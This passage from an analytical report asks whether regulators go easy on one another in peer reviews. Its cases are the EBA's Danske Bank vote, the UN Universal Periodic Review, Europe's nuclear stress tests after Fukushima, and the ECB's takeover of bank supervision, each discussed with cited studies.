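- **A permanent secretariat.** Staff with no regulator of their own to protect face no return visit, so the cost disappears. They may still worry about a budget that the members control, and if the members vote on the final text, leniency can come back at that stage.
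- **Publication.** A reviewer whose soft report is public may look foolish when the regulator later fails, so honesty might be worth 6 points instead of 2. But a public report also hurts its subject more, perhaps 8 points instead of 5. Harshness now pays if *d* is below 0.75. That makes honesty easier in this example, but with other numbers publication could make it harder.

The numbers are invented, and the game applies only if A has noticed B's faults. The IMF's team in Dublin missed most of the regulator's faults, so a soft report doesn't prove that there was a bargain.

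### The vote on Danske Bank

Between 2007 and 2015, around €200 billion in suspicious payments passed through the Estonian branch of Denmark's Danske Bank. In September 2018 the European Commission asked the European Banking Authority (EBA) to investigate whether the Danish and Estonian supervisors had broken EU law.

The European Banking Authority (EBA) is an EU agency that sets detailed standards for banking and checks that national supervisors do their jobs. Its Board of Supervisors makes its main decisions, and the board's voting members are the heads of those national supervisors. Peers would therefore decide the outcome of the investigation, even though it was a legal procedure and not a peer review.

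EU law required a panel of the EBA's chair and six board members from countries not involved in the case. The EBA (2019) told its board in February that a call for panel candidates had attracted no interest. The EBA eventually formed a panel, and EBA staff drafted findings of four breaches of EU banking and anti-money-laundering law between 2007 and 2014. The panel adopted the draft and sent it to the full board.

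The European Court of Auditors' *EU efforts to fight money laundering in the banking sector are fragmented* (2021) found that the investigation by European Banking Authority (EBA) staff was comprehensive. The auditors also found written evidence of attempts to lobby panel members during deliberations. The EBA had detailed rules for such investigations, but none on whether other board members could approach the panel.

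The board met in Paris on 16 April 2019. The minutes, the EBA's *Board of Supervisors meeting* (2019), record that the Danish and Estonian members defended their authorities and said the draft stretched the law beyond what was reasonable. Many colleagues at least partly agreed. They objected that the draft might be judging old conduct by current standards, that it relied too heavily on information from a country outside the EU, and that the timetable had been too short. They also doubted that the directives in force at the time imposed duties clear enough for a supervisor to breach.

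Some members accepted that, with hindsight, both authorities had failed in their supervision. But they added that "criticism could be directed against other supervisors" whose banks had collapsed or broken the rules on a large scale. This is the part of the minutes closest to the reasoning in the game. A supervisor who condemned the Danish and Estonian authorities would be setting a standard by which their own authority might be judged in the next scandal.

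Only France voted for the draft. Thirteen countries voted against it, including Denmark and Estonia, and the other 14 abstained or were absent, according to MLex's *Danske laundering probe saw Danish, Estonian supervisors vote on their own case* (2021). VIXIO's *Estonia And Denmark Regulators Helped Vote Down EBA's Proposal* (2021) reported that Germany, Ireland and the United Kingdom were among those that abstained. So at most one of the six supervisors on the panel that put the draft forward voted for it in the full board.

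The EBA kept the voting record secret until October 2021, then released it after a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU bodies. The Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Banking Authority's refusal to grant public access*, issued in February 2022, concluded that the Danish and Estonian members should not have voted. The EBA replied that its founding law had not provided for excluding anyone, and that the Commission had once advised it that no member should ever lose the vote. It also argued that publishing individual votes would expose members to outside pressure. The Ombudsman thought secrecy was more likely to increase pressure, especially from the colleagues under investigation.

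### Was it leniency or law?

Jesper Berg, head of the Danish supervisor, told MLex that the "massive vote" showed there had been no breach. That overstates the result, since half the board did not vote either way. But his own vote made no difference, because the draft would still have lost by eleven votes to one without Denmark and Estonia.

The legal objections were also serious, and a board of disinterested lawyers might have rejected the draft too. In EBA's *Request to investigate a possible breach of Union law under Article 17* (2019), the letter reporting the result to the Commission, the interim chair wrote that many members did not consider the relevant duties "clear and unconditional". The Commission itself later asked how anyone could hold supervisors accountable under directives that set only minimum standards.

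Pervenche Berès, who had steered a reform of the EU's financial authorities through the European Parliament, said the supervisors had wanted to "bury the scandal and protect each other" (social-ecologie.eu, *Danske Bank the scandal proves the urgent need of independent authorities*). She did not believe that law was the reason for their leniency.

An earlier case gives her some support. In July 2018 the same board found that Malta's anti-laundering unit had breached EU law in supervising Pilatus Bank. The unit had no seat on the board, though another Maltese authority did and took part in the vote. The two authorities the board cleared in the Danske case were both members. Two cases cannot establish a pattern, and these two also differed in other ways, since the events in the Danske case were older and harder to classify as breaches of the law. The lobbying is better evidence, because it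 shows that somebody tried to influence the panel outside the formal procedure.

The vote also discouraged later investigations. The Commission had asked the EBA to examine two other cases. The European Court of Auditors found that the EBA took 13 months to reject one request and 26 months to reject the other, citing the board's earlier decision. By 2021, more than ten years after it gained the power to make such findings, the EBA had found a supervisor in breach of EU law over money laundering only once, in the Maltese case.

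### What the EU changed

During the debate, some members suggested that a peer review would have suited the Danske case better, since it could reveal concerns about a supervisor without declaring a breach of law. The EU was already rewriting its rules for such reviews. The Commission had proposed the reform in 2017 and the Parliament adopted its position on the day the board met, so the reform was not a response to the vote. It took effect in January 2020.

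The preamble to the new law, in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2175 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), states that peer reviews should cover the independence of supervisors as well as the consistency of their methods. Several of the new rules resemble the changes to the game:

- A member of the EBA's own staff chairs each review committee, which also includes officials from national supervisors.
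- The committee must assess the supervisor's resources, governance and degree of independence.
- Board members with an interest in a case must declare it and stay out of both the discussion and the vote.
- The EBA must publish the main findings, although the board can withhold passages that might endanger financial stability.
- Two years after publication, the EBA must report on what the supervisor has done in response.

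The law also changed the effect of not voting. In April 2019 the Danske draft needed a majority in favour, so every abstention helped to defeat it. A peer review report now passes unless a majority of the board's voting members object in writing within eight working days. Under that rule, thirteen objections from 28 members would not have stopped the draft. However, any three members can demand a discussion and an ordinary vote, and a report with only one supporter would lose that vote, as the Danske draft did.

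Another new rule makes it harder to water down a report unnoticed. If the EBA's published findings differ from those of the review committee, the EBA must send the committee's version in confidence to the Parliament, the Commission and the Council, where member governments sit. A member of the Parliament could then ask why the findings had changed.

Supervisors still have a good deal of control. Berès had wanted an executive board with independent members, but the final law kept a management board of the EBA's chair and six supervisors elected by their peers. The EBA's *Decision on establishing a framework for ad-hoc peer review committees* (2020) requires the chair of each review committee to consult this board while drafting, so that all reports apply the same method. The aim is sensible, but the consultation gives supervisors an early look at criticism of their colleagues. The auditors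 concluded in 2021 that the main weaknesses in the EBA's governance remained.

The same law governs ESMA. The agency published its new review method in June 2020, and Wired-Gov's *ESMA Announces New Methodology For Peer Reviews* (2020) lists more independent reviews as one of its aims. The scale of the Wirecard scandal helped ESMA to criticise BaFin later that year, and the new rules may have helped too.

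### How allies treat each other at the United Nations

The UN's Universal Periodic Review provides far more evidence than the Danske vote, which was a single decision behind closed doors, because states make thousands of recommendations to one another in public. Every few years, diplomats in Geneva discuss each state's human rights record and recommend changes. The government under review accepts each recommendation or only "notes" it. UPR Info, a non-governmental organisation in Geneva, records the recommendations and grades each by how much the state would have to do, from 1 for almost nothing to 5 for a specific action.

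Terman and Voeten (2018) used statistics on the review and found that states criticised their friends and allies less than they criticised others. But governments were more likely to accept a critical recommendation from a friend than a substantially identical one from a state with weaker ties. They argue that governments expect attacks from rivals and can dismiss them as hostile, whereas ignoring a friend may damage a relationship they need.

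Comparing near-identical recommendations matters because friends might otherwise seem persuasive simply by asking for easier things. But a government that accepts a recommendation has only promised to act on it. The study also shows leniency between friends, which is not necessarily reciprocal. A state may spare an ally because it wants to keep a military base there, not because it is thinking about its own next review.

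Leniency can also affect which subjects reviewers raise. In related research on the same review, Terman found that rivals tended to criticise each other on sensitive matters that threaten a government's legitimacy, while friends kept to safer topics. A regulator's reviewers could likewise write at length about staff training and only briefly about the minister, and their report would still look thorough and contain plenty of recommendations.

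In a 2017 article based on interviews and a survey, the political scientist Valentina Carraro compared the Universal Periodic Review, in which governments review one another, with the UN's treaty bodies, committees of experts who examine states' compliance with particular human rights treaties. Participants saw the Universal Periodic Review as much more political than the committees' work. This suggests that reviewers who serve in a personal capacity are less influenced by their governments' friendships with other states, although governments nominate and elect the experts too. Her evidence is based on participants' perceptions, and they may have judged the experts too kindly or the diplomats too harshly.

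These findings make it harder to choose a team to review a regulator. Reviewers from a rival country may write more frankly, but the host can more easily dismiss them. Reviewers from friendly neighbours may omit the worst problem, but if they mention it, the host will probably take it seriously. A mixed team under a chair from the permanent staff looks like the best compromise, provided the friendly reviewers cannot remove what the others have written.

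In the CISAC interview *State shaming often ineffective*, Terman said that public criticism by outsiders often backfires and can lead to worse behaviour. She was speaking of human rights, where a government can rally voters against foreign critics. Voters seem less likely to rally behind a bank supervisor's inspection schedule, but a minister could still present foreign criticism as an attack on a national industry.

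### Reviewers whose organisation promotes the industry

Reviewers might also go easy on a regulator because their own organisation wants the industry to grow. Under its founding statute, the IAEA's aim is to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity". The Chicago Convention of 1944, which created the UN's aviation body, ICAO, lists developing international air transport among its aims. Both organisations also have safety duties.

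The Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994 under the IAEA's auspices, requires each member state to ensure an "effective separation" between its nuclear regulator and any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. This rule does not apply to the IAEA. Critics see a contradiction in an agency that promotes nuclear power and also sends teams to check whether national regulators are independent of promoters. A damning report could turn the public against reactors, which would set back one of the agency's aims.

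The IAEA's defenders reply that separate departments handle nuclear safety and nuclear energy, so the officials who organise reviews are not the ones who help countries plan power stations. They add that each finding rests on published standards and that the foreign regulators on the teams have no duty to promote nuclear energy. The IAEA also doesn't license reactors or earn fees from keeping them open, so it has less to gain from leniency than a ministry with an energy plan to fulfil.

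The first reply is weaker than it looks because both departments answer to the same director general, much as Japan's regulator and its energy agency answered to the same minister in 2007. Published standards help more, but the team in Tokyo still applied one of them leniently. The foreign regulators are independent of the IAEA's mandate, but they are also lenient in the hope of similar treatment, since their own countries may invite a mission later.

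No study seems to have established whether the mandate to promote the industry softens reports. The 2007 report on Japan fits the critics' theory, but a short visit, a helpful host and a habit of politeness could explain it equally well. The IMF was just as reassuring about Ireland, although it has no mandate to promote banks. The EBA's board, which has no such mandate either, rejected findings that its own staff had prepared.

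ICAO's treatment of Thailand is a clear counterexample. In June 2015 ICAO publicly marked the country with a red flag for failing to resolve a significant safety concern in how it certified its airlines, and did not remove the flag until October 2017. Thailand depends heavily on tourists who arrive by air, so the warning hurt the traffic that ICAO exists to develop. One could reply that it is easier to be strict with Thailand than with the United States, or that unsafe airlines are bad for aviation in the long run. The second point also applies to nuclear power, since after Fukushima an agency that wanted more reactors had good reason to wish its reviewers had been harsher.

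To test whether a mandate to promote the industry makes reviewers more lenient, a researcher would have to compare reports on the same regulators by one organisation with that mandate and one without it. The reviews would have to take place at about the same time, with similar access and visits of similar length.

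## What did Europe's nuclear stress tests add after Fukushima?

An IRRS mission examines one regulator at a time, so readers of its report cannot easily tell whether a fault is common or unusual. After the Fukushima accident, European regulators tried a different kind of review, the "stress tests". Between June 2011 and April 2012, nuclear operators in 17 countries answered the same questions about earthquakes, floods and power failures. Their regulators checked the answers, and foreign experts then reviewed the regulators' work. The tests concerned plant safety, and nobody asked the reviewers whether a regulator was independent, but some of the answers are informative about independence too.

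### From a summit to a plant visit

On 24 and 25 March 2011, two weeks after the tsunami, the EU's heads of government asked for a safety review of every nuclear plant in the Union. They gave the job to the European Commission and the European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group (ENSREG), which brings together the national regulators and the Commission. WENRA, an association of western European regulators, drafted the questions in April, and ENSREG and the Commission agreed on the final text on 24 May.

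This common specification covered three topics: natural disasters, the loss of electricity or cooling, and the handling of an accident in which the fuel melts. Operators had to report what each plant was designed to withstand and how much more it could take. They also had to look for "cliff edges", where slightly deeper water or slightly stronger shaking would suddenly disable safety equipment. For floods, they had to raise the assumed water level step by step and see what would fail.

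Operators reported by 31 October 2011. Each regulator assessed these reports, demanded more where it saw fit, and sent a national report to the Commission by 31 December. Participation was voluntary, but all 14 EU countries with working nuclear plants took part, as did Switzerland, Ukraine and Lithuania, which was dismantling its own. The EU had 132 reactors in operation.

The peer review began on 1 January 2012. According to ENSREG's *Stress tests performed on European nuclear power plants* (2012), more than 70 reviewers from 24 countries, including some without nuclear power, read the national reports and sent over 2,000 written questions. In February they met in Luxembourg for two weeks, split into three teams by topic, and questioned every country on each topic. In March, teams of eight spent three or four days in each country and visited one plant of their choice. Nobody could review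 their own country. The host regulator could comment on the draft, but the team decided the final text, and ENSREG published all 17 country reports.

Host countries had much less say over what reviewers saw in the European stress tests than Japan had in Tokyo in 2007. But the organisers took account of which countries each state wanted to review, and each country under review had to confirm its review team. A regulator that expected trouble from a particular neighbour might have been able to keep that neighbour off the team.

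### What the reviewers found

The national regulators concluded that no plant had to close for technical reasons. The European Commission's *comprehensive risk and safety assessments ("stress tests") of nuclear power plants* (2012) reports this conclusion but adds that the Commission had no power to make such a judgement itself. It also found that nearly every plant needed improvements, hundreds in all. For example:

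- At four reactors in two countries, operators would have less than an hour to restore safety functions after losing all electricity or cooling water.
- Ten reactors had no instruments on site to measure earthquakes.
- Only four countries had extra safety systems that were fully separate from the normal ones and protected against outside events, for instance in a bunker.
- Seven countries already had mobile equipment, such as diesel generators, for use in an emergency.

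The European Commission found that, in many cases, operators had still not carried out the safety measures that countries agreed on after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. This was the most awkward finding for the regulators. ENSREG called for urgent work on the containment, the shell around a reactor that is the last barrier to a radioactive release. Its main recommendations included filtered vents, which relieve pressure inside the shell while trapping much of the radioactive material, and devices that prevent hydrogen explosions without power.

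Each country then wrote a national action plan with a timetable, and regulators reviewed one another's plans at a workshop in April 2013. The Commission estimated the total cost for the EU at €10 billion to €25 billion and wanted most of the work finished by 2015. Each country remained responsible for checking that its own work was done.

### What a comparison says about a regulator

Only a few countries assessed floods as the specification required. Many argued that a flood higher than the one their plants were built for was too unlikely to be worth analysing. The reviewers accepted this where the local geography ruled such a flood out, and asked the other regulators to consider requiring the full analysis. On earthquakes, nearly half the countries used neither of the two established methods for calculating how much extra shaking a plant could survive, and simply stated that some margin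 existed.

A team visiting one of these countries alone might have found the argument reasonable. It is harder to accept when a neighbouring regulator has made its operators do the calculation. The difference could mean that the first country's regulator defers to its industry, but that regulator could also have too few earthquake specialists or, as ENSREG thought possible, have run out of time. Reviewers can use comparisons to find such differences, but they still have to examine each case to explain them.

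The stress tests also provided a rough measure of regulators' actual independence. Operators made their proposals in October and regulators issued their conclusions in December, so outsiders could see what each regulator had added. A regulator may have added nothing because the operator had been thorough, but that explanation is less convincing if it happens at plant after plant. ENSREG praised the regulators as "highly pro-active", but it based this on national reports the regulators had written themselves.

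Comparing regulators with one another works badly when they all share a fault. Hardly any country had properly examined how its plants would cope with weather more extreme than they were designed for, so no regulator looked worse than the rest. The reviewers noticed the gap because they also compared the countries' answers with a written specification.

ENSREG's main report made it hard for the public to compare countries. It refers to "a small number of countries" or "nearly half", and readers have to search 17 annexes to identify them. NS Energy, a trade publication, noted that the Commission's October paper compared countries, whereas each final country report had covered only one. The Commission is not a nuclear regulator, so it did not have to worry that the countries it compared would later review it.

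### The objections

At a public meeting in Brussels in January 2012, participants questioned whether the review was independent. Operators had supplied the data, regulators had checked it, and other regulators had nominated most of the reviewers who checked the regulators' work. Wenisch and Becker (2012) wrote *Critical Review of the EU Stress Test performed on Nuclear Power Plants* for Greenpeace, which campaigns against nuclear power. According to WISE, an anti-nuclear information service, they too objected that the people carrying out and vetting the tests were partial, and they also objected that the tests had no criteria for passing or failing.

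ENSREG had a conflict-of-interest rule, published its reports and required host regulators to give reviewers access to all necessary information. It also conceded that the process could not verify everything and was no substitute for the detailed work of national regulators. The reviewers might well have missed a mistaken assumption, therefore, if a regulator and its operators shared it.

The complaint that the tests had no pass mark was strong in April 2012, since a test that nobody can fail is bound to reassure. By October it was weaker, because the Commission had listed some fairly exact requirements, such as having more than an hour to restore safety functions. It had also counted the reactors that fell short, though it still could not order any of them to close.

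Critics also thought the tests left out too much. A separate group of security experts from the member states dealt with terrorism, and it discussed methods without looking at individual plants. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the group's conclusions did not appear in the public report on the stress tests. The Commission replied that a crashing aircraft would threaten a reactor largely by cutting off power and cooling, which the tests had covered. But it admitted that neither group had answered every question about aircraft, and a seminar in September 2012 found that countries assessed the danger to existing plants quite differently. Evacuation and other measures outside the plant were also beyond the reviewers' remit, although 111 of the EU's reactors had more than 100,000 people living within 30 kilometres.

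The plant visits were short. In Germany, the reviewers gathered information at the Grafenrheinfeld plant on emergency arrangements and certain equipment but did not evaluate the plant as a whole, according to the German Environment Ministry's *Review of European nuclear power plants to be continued*. The EU's energy commissioner, Günther Oettinger, agreed that more was needed and announced further visits. "Soundness is more important than timing", he said, according to World Nuclear News' *Stress tests on the home straight*. Teams went to eight more plants, bringing the total to 23 of the EU's 58 sites with working reactors.

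The stress tests covered extreme events and did not check the condition of reactor steel. They were never meant to uncover every fault, and reviewers could not have done so in a few days on site. In the summer of 2012, a few months after the reviewers had finished with Belgium, inspectors found thousands of small flaws in the steel reactor vessel at Doel 3.

### What the 2014 directive changed

When ENSREG endorsed the peer review report in April 2012, Austria's representative abstained. Nuclear Engineering International also reported that most members thought it was not the right time to discuss a review of national nuclear safety laws. But the Commission discussed those laws in October. It called the EU's existing rules on regulators' independence "minimal" and thought they might not prevent a country from splitting regulation between several bodies or placing it directly inside a ministry.

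In July 2014, the EU amended its Nuclear Safety Directive through Directive 2014/87/Euratom, which requires governments to ensure that the regulator is effectively independent of undue influence in its decisions. The 2009 directive had already called for the regulator to be functionally separate from any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. The 2014 text adds that the regulator must not seek or take instructions from such a body. It must also have its own adequate budget, enough qualified staff and procedures for handling conflicts of interest, and it must be able to publish safety information without anyone else's clearance.

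Japan's NISA would have struggled to meet the directive's rule on instructions, since the minister who signed its licences also promoted nuclear power. But the directive does not forbid a regulator to be part of a ministry, so someone still has to examine how the two deal with each other.

That task falls mainly to the reviews of the national framework. At least once every ten years, each member state must assess its nuclear safety laws and its regulator, and invite an international peer review of "relevant segments" of both. This duty dates from 2009, and governments usually meet it by inviting an IRRS mission. An EU government therefore cannot avoid outside review by not asking for one, although "relevant segments" leaves it some choice about what the reviewers examine. The Commission can take legal action against a country that fails to put the directive into national law, and it opened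 cases against twelve over the 2009 version. A country faces no comparable penalty for ignoring a reviewer's recommendation.

The 2014 directive also made a process similar to the stress tests permanent. At least every six years, member states must assess themselves on one technical subject, invite the others to review the result, publish reports and follow up the relevant findings. The preamble, however, says the summary report "should not aim to rank the safety of nuclear installations". Avoiding rankings may encourage operators to be candid, but it also makes it harder for journalists and members of parliament to see when their national regulator has fallen behind.

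### Old pipes and fire doors

The first of these topical peer reviews, in 2017 and 2018, dealt with ageing at power plants and the larger research reactors. It looked in detail at electrical cables, hidden pipework, reactor vessels and concrete containments. Its main conclusion, which the Council of the European Union (2019) recorded, was that every country with nuclear power plants had a programme for managing ageing. ENSREG lists what countries promised to do next, including to inspect hidden pipes better and make ageing programmes for research reactors more formal.

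The second review, on fire protection, covered 122 installations in 22 countries, and the teams listed 56 points on which a country should improve. According to ENSREG's *2nd Topical Peer Review Summary Report* (2025), countries had already reported 43 of these as faults in their self-assessments, so the reviewers added 13.

Four of those 13 concerned earthquakes, which can start fires and disable the equipment meant to put them out. Belgium had reported that the fire analysis for its Tihange 3 reactor ought to consider fires caused by an earthquake. The reviewers came to the same conclusion about four Finnish reactors, though Finland had not mentioned this in its own report. When countries answer a common set of questions, reviewers can use one country's admission to decide what to ask another.

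The high share of self-reported faults may mean that the countries were honest and thorough, or that the reviewers found little beyond what they were told. The reviewers had fewer chances to check than in 2012. National regulators made the final choice of installations, and site visits concentrated on research reactors rather than power plants. ENSREG acknowledged that it had too few expert reviewers for such a broad subject.

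Follow-up has been slow to appear. In July 2026, more than a year after the summary report, ENSREG's *EU-level reports TPR II* still said the action plans would be published "when available". Britain, which has left the EU and takes part by choice, published its plan that September. *Regulator confirms UK nuclear fire safety standards are robust following European-wide review* (2026), from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, lists three areas for improvement, all of which the operators had identified themselves.

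One finding concerned Sellafield, a large site for nuclear waste and decommissioning in north-west England. Some of its facilities had no single fire strategy covering nuclear safety, people's lives and property. Britain disclosed this in its 2023 self-assessment, and the reviewers made it a formal finding in 2024. By September 2026 ONR could report that a new programme of fire strategies was in place, though it gave no date by which every facility would have one. The operator knew about the gap before the foreign reviewers did, but the review put it on a public list and obliged the regulator to account for what happened next.

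## Why did Europe move bank supervision out of national hands?

Europe's nuclear reviewers could list a fault publicly, but the national regulator decided how to respond. Euro area governments went further with large banks, agreeing in 2012 to let the European Central Bank (ECB) supervise them directly, which it began doing in November 2014. This arrangement, the Single Supervisory Mechanism, was the first part of a wider project called banking union.

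The move rested on the view that national supervisors had protected their home banks. Germany's finance minister, Wolfgang Schäuble, held that they lacked the incentive to be strict, according to *European banking union will be no friend of vibrant financial services*, a critical article from the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market think tank. A supervisor who exposes a large bank's losses can expect job cuts, a bill for her country's taxpayers and questions about her own earlier work. If she waits, the bank may recover, or other countries may have to share the bill.

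National supervisors could also apply European rules leniently. In 2011 the EBA told many large banks to hold more capital, and national authorities implemented the requirement. *Supranational Rules, National Discretion*, by Gropp, Mosk and colleagues, found that these banks reported more capital without a matching rise in the owners' funds shown in their accounts, and without becoming less risky. Banks inflated their reported capital more in countries where lending looked likely to shrink, which the paper interprets as a sign that national authorities had been lenient with domestic banks.

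### How Spain's savings banks hid their losses

Spain's savings banks, the *cajas*, had grown to about half of the country's financial system, according to Santos (2014). They had no shareholders. Local and regional governments appointed a large share of their board members, who sat alongside representatives of depositors, staff and founders.

The cajas lent heavily to a property boom in which real house prices more than doubled between 1999 and 2007. Cuñat and Garicano (2010) report in *Did Good Cajas Extend Bad Loans?* that Spanish lenders had almost €500 billion in loans to developers and builders by the end of 2008, about half of the country's annual income. Some cajas were much more cautious than others. Across 30 of them, property's share of lending in 2007 ranged from 13% to 44%.

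When the boom ended, the worst cajas extended or refinanced loans that borrowers could not repay, so the loans did not count as bad. According to the economist Luis Garicano's *Five lessons from the Spanish cajas debacle for a new euro-wide supervisor* (VoxEU, 2012), the central bank, the Banco de España, took over Caja Castilla-La Mancha in March 2009 and found that 17.6% of its loans were bad, more than twice the share the caja had reported. Garicano thinks the Banco de España should then have ordered an audit of the whole sector. Instead, it treated each failure as a separate surprise, and bad loans jumped similarly at the next two cajas it took over.

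Outsiders could see that something was wrong. An analyst at Credit Suisse noticed that bad loans rose in the first two months of each quarter and fell in the third, when lenders had to report them. Total loans to developers also kept growing while large developers went bankrupt and few new projects began.

The full audit came three and a half years after the first takeover. By then Spain had asked for European help, and its partners trusted the Banco de España so little that they insisted that an outside consulting firm, Oliver Wyman, run the stress tests. Garicano put the three worst cajas' capital gap at €54 billion, including money Spain had already injected. That was more than 5% of the country's annual income.

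### Why the Banco de España held back

Garicano saw no sign of outright corruption at the Banco de España. The officials who had to uncover a caja's losses had often supervised it during the boom, so they would have been exposing their own mistakes. Spain had also sensibly made its banks build up general reserves in good years, but these reserves absorbed the early losses and delayed recognition of the problem. And until the summer of 2012 Spain had no adequate legal procedure for dealing with failed banks, so an audit would have revealed capital shortfalls that the supervisor had no means to cover.

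He thought politics mattered most. Well-connected former politicians ran some of the worst cajas, and the supervisor did not want to confront them. Even the rescue mergers followed party and regional lines. Politicians from the same party controlled Caja Madrid and Valencia's Bancaja, two of the most troubled cajas. Both became part of Bankia, which the state then had to nationalise. Galicia's two cajas merged because the region wanted its own bank, and the state had to nationalise that one too.

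The statistical evidence on politics is more mixed. Cuñat and Garicano compared the careers of chairmen of Spanish savings banks (cajas) since 2001 with the cajas' bad loans in mid-2009, when the average share of bad loans was roughly 4 to 5%. That share was about 0.8 percentage points higher at cajas whose chairmen had held elected office. It was about one point higher where chairmen lacked banking experience, and about one point higher where they lacked postgraduate education. Whether a political party dominated the board made no clear difference.

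Cuñat and Garicano warn that some other factor could explain both the weak chairmen and the bad loans. Their figures on bad loans came from the cajas' own reports, which later audits showed to be unreliable. They had to leave out Caja Castilla-La Mancha because its share of bad loans jumped when the Banco de España took over. If well-connected cajas hid more of their losses, the true effect of politics could be larger than they measured. The study shows how the cajas lent but does not measure how strictly anyone supervised them.

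The Banco de España's own inspectors were harsher. A report by their association found frequent signs of possible crimes at banks and said the central bank's normal response was to "look the other way", according to The Irish Times' *Bank of Spain criticised by report*. The central bank's executive commission disputed the findings, and a spokesman called the report informal, according to Central Banking's *Bank of Spain executives hit back at negligence claims*. The inspectors had an obvious interest in blaming their superiors, but Honohan's team had found much the same in Ireland, where senior officials set aside demands that junior supervisors had made of banks.

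In Spain, local politicians helped run the lenders, and their parties also influenced the institutions that were supposed to restrain them. This differs from the usual form of capture, in which an industry wins over a regulator from outside. A Finnish or Dutch supervisor would have had no obligations to a political party in Valencia.

### What changed in November 2014

The ECB took over direct supervision of roughly 130 banks, which held about 85% of the euro area's banking assets. A bank normally qualifies if its assets exceed €30 billion or a fifth of its home country's GDP. National authorities kept supervising the smaller banks, although the ECB may take over supervision of one that gets into serious trouble.

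A joint team supervises each large bank. Haselmann, Singla and Vig (2022) explain in *Supranational Supervision* that the team's coordinator must not be a national of the country where the bank has its headquarters. A deputy from the home country's authority, ECB staff and other national officials work under the coordinator. If the bank has a significant business in another euro area country, that country's supervisor also sends staff. The main decisions go to a Supervisory Board, which includes a representative of each national authority.

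Before taking over bank supervision, the ECB checked whether banks' assets were worth what their accounts said, and then ran a stress test. The ECB (2014) published the results for 130 banks nine days before it took charge. The banks had overvalued their assets by €48 billion, and 25 of them were short of capital by a total of €25 billion. These figures overlap because part of the overvaluation contributed to the shortfall. At its press conference, the ECB therefore put the overall impact at €62 billion, which was the shortfall plus €37 billion of corrections that banks could absorb.

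The review also added €136 billion to the banks' bad loans and similar exposures. Part of this increase came from applying one definition across countries that had used different ones, so not all of it represents hidden losses. Nine of the 25 banks were Italian and only one was Spanish, according to Mondaq's *ECB comprehensive assessment results announced* (2014), probably because Spain had already been through its audit and rescue.

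The ECB had good reason to be thorough, because any loss it found in October 2014 was a predecessor's fault, but it would be partly to blame for one that surfaced a year later. The Spanish supervisors had had the opposite incentive.

### Are distant supervisors stricter?

American banking offers a good test because federal and state examiners take turns at many banks. A 1994 law lets them switch every 12 or 18 months, so a bank cannot choose the gentler examiner for a bad year. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) studied these rotations from 1996 to 2010. Examiners grade each bank from 1, the best, to 5.

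Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades, and 69% of the more serious ones, to a grade of 3 or worse, when each kind of examiner would have made about half if they were equally strict. State examiners then tended to raise the grades again. The difference was largest in the grade for a bank's management, where examiners have the most discretion. Banks also held more capital and reported more bad loans when it was the federal examiners' turn. More banks failed in states where local examiners were especially lenient compared with federal ones.

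Agarwal and colleagues found that concern for the local economy best explained why state examiners were more lenient than federal ones. When a state's unemployment was one standard deviation higher, the gap in leniency was about 50% wider. Poorly trained and inexperienced staff were also more lenient. The researchers found no support for corruption as an explanation, or for the theory that examiners are lenient because they hope banks will hire them. If anything, states whose examiners often moved into finance were stricter.

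This suggests that a local supervisor can be too lenient without being captured. But convictions of public officials and later careers are crude measures of industry influence. State examiners were also more lenient with larger banks, which employ more people and are harder to understand, but pay the state higher fees.

Haselmann and colleagues studied German loan records from 2008 to 2017. The amount of capital a bank must hold against a loan depends on the loan's "risk weight". A €100 loan with a weight of 50% counts as €50, so at a minimum ratio of 10.5% the bank needs €5.25 of capital. Large banks calculate the weights with their own models, which supervisors must approve. A lenient supervisor can therefore let a bank hold less capital without changing any rule.

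The study covered 43 German banks, 29 of which moved to the ECB, and focused on companies that borrowed from both groups. If a company became riskier, all its lenders should have noticed, so a change in only one group's risk weights pointed to the supervisor. After the move, the banks under the ECB raised their risk weights by about 7 percentage points compared with the others. In the example above, the bank would need about €6 instead of €5.25. Loss rates on the loans had not changed, so the loans had probably not become riskier.

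Before the ECB took over their supervision, the larger banks reported risk weights 8.2 points lower than smaller banks did for the same borrower, even though they lost more on those loans. That advantage then disappeared. If German supervisors had mainly been shielding weak banks, banks with heavy losses should have had a similar advantage, but the study found none. Favouring large banks looks more like capture, though the study cannot show that any bank asked for it.

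Foreign supervisors also seem to have mattered. Among banks of similar size and complexity, those whose supervisory teams had a smaller share of domestic staff reported higher risk weights. This comparison makes it less likely that the main result merely reflects a difference between large and small banks.

*Banking Supervision, Monetary Policy and Risk-Taking* (Altavilla, Boucinha and colleagues, 2019) compared national with central supervision using 15 European credit registers. Under central supervision, banks lent less to high-risk companies and more to companies that had kept up their payments, especially where the banks operated in countries under financial stress. Some of the researchers worked at the ECB, but their result agrees with the German one on risky lending. *The Single Supervisory Mechanism, Loan Growth vs. Volatility, and Granular Risk Spillovers* (Baum, Ludolph and Tonzer,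 2026) found steadier loan growth at banks under the ECB, using data from 2010 to 2021. However, steadier lending is weak evidence of whether a supervisor stands up to banks.

### What a distant supervisor may not find out

A central supervisor relies on local staff for much of its information, but its strictness may discourage them from gathering it. *Supervisory Incentives in a Banking Union* (2016), by Elena Carletti, Giovanni Dell'Ariccia and Robert Marquez, describes this problem.

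Suppose a bank is equally likely to be hopeless, weak or sound, and a local inspector can find out which with 1 point of effort. She gains 6 points if a hopeless bank closes. She loses 4 if a weak one closes, because it might have recovered and local companies need its loans. If she decides, she will close only a hopeless bank, so inspecting is worth a third of 6, or 2 points, and she does it. A stricter central supervisor would close the weak bank too. Inspecting is then worth a third of 2 (6 minus 4), or about 0.7 points, which is less than the effort it takes. She stops inspecting, so the central supervisor lacks the evidence it needs to use its power to close banks.

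Central control can still make banks safer if the gain from higher standards outweighs the loss of information. *The architecture of supervision* (2019), an ECB working paper, also lists greater distance from the banks and a possible loss of specialisation as drawbacks of centralising.

The German data show signs of such a loss. For less risky loans, the models of banks under the ECB became worse at predicting which borrowers would default, while models at nationally supervised banks improved. The ECB's banks also gave their borrowers more similar default estimates, with a spread 6% narrower than the other group's. Haselmann and colleagues conclude that the central supervisor treats banks more equally but knows less about them. They cannot tell whether inspectors had stopped looking, as in the theory, or the ECB was new to the job.

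### How much supervision really moved?

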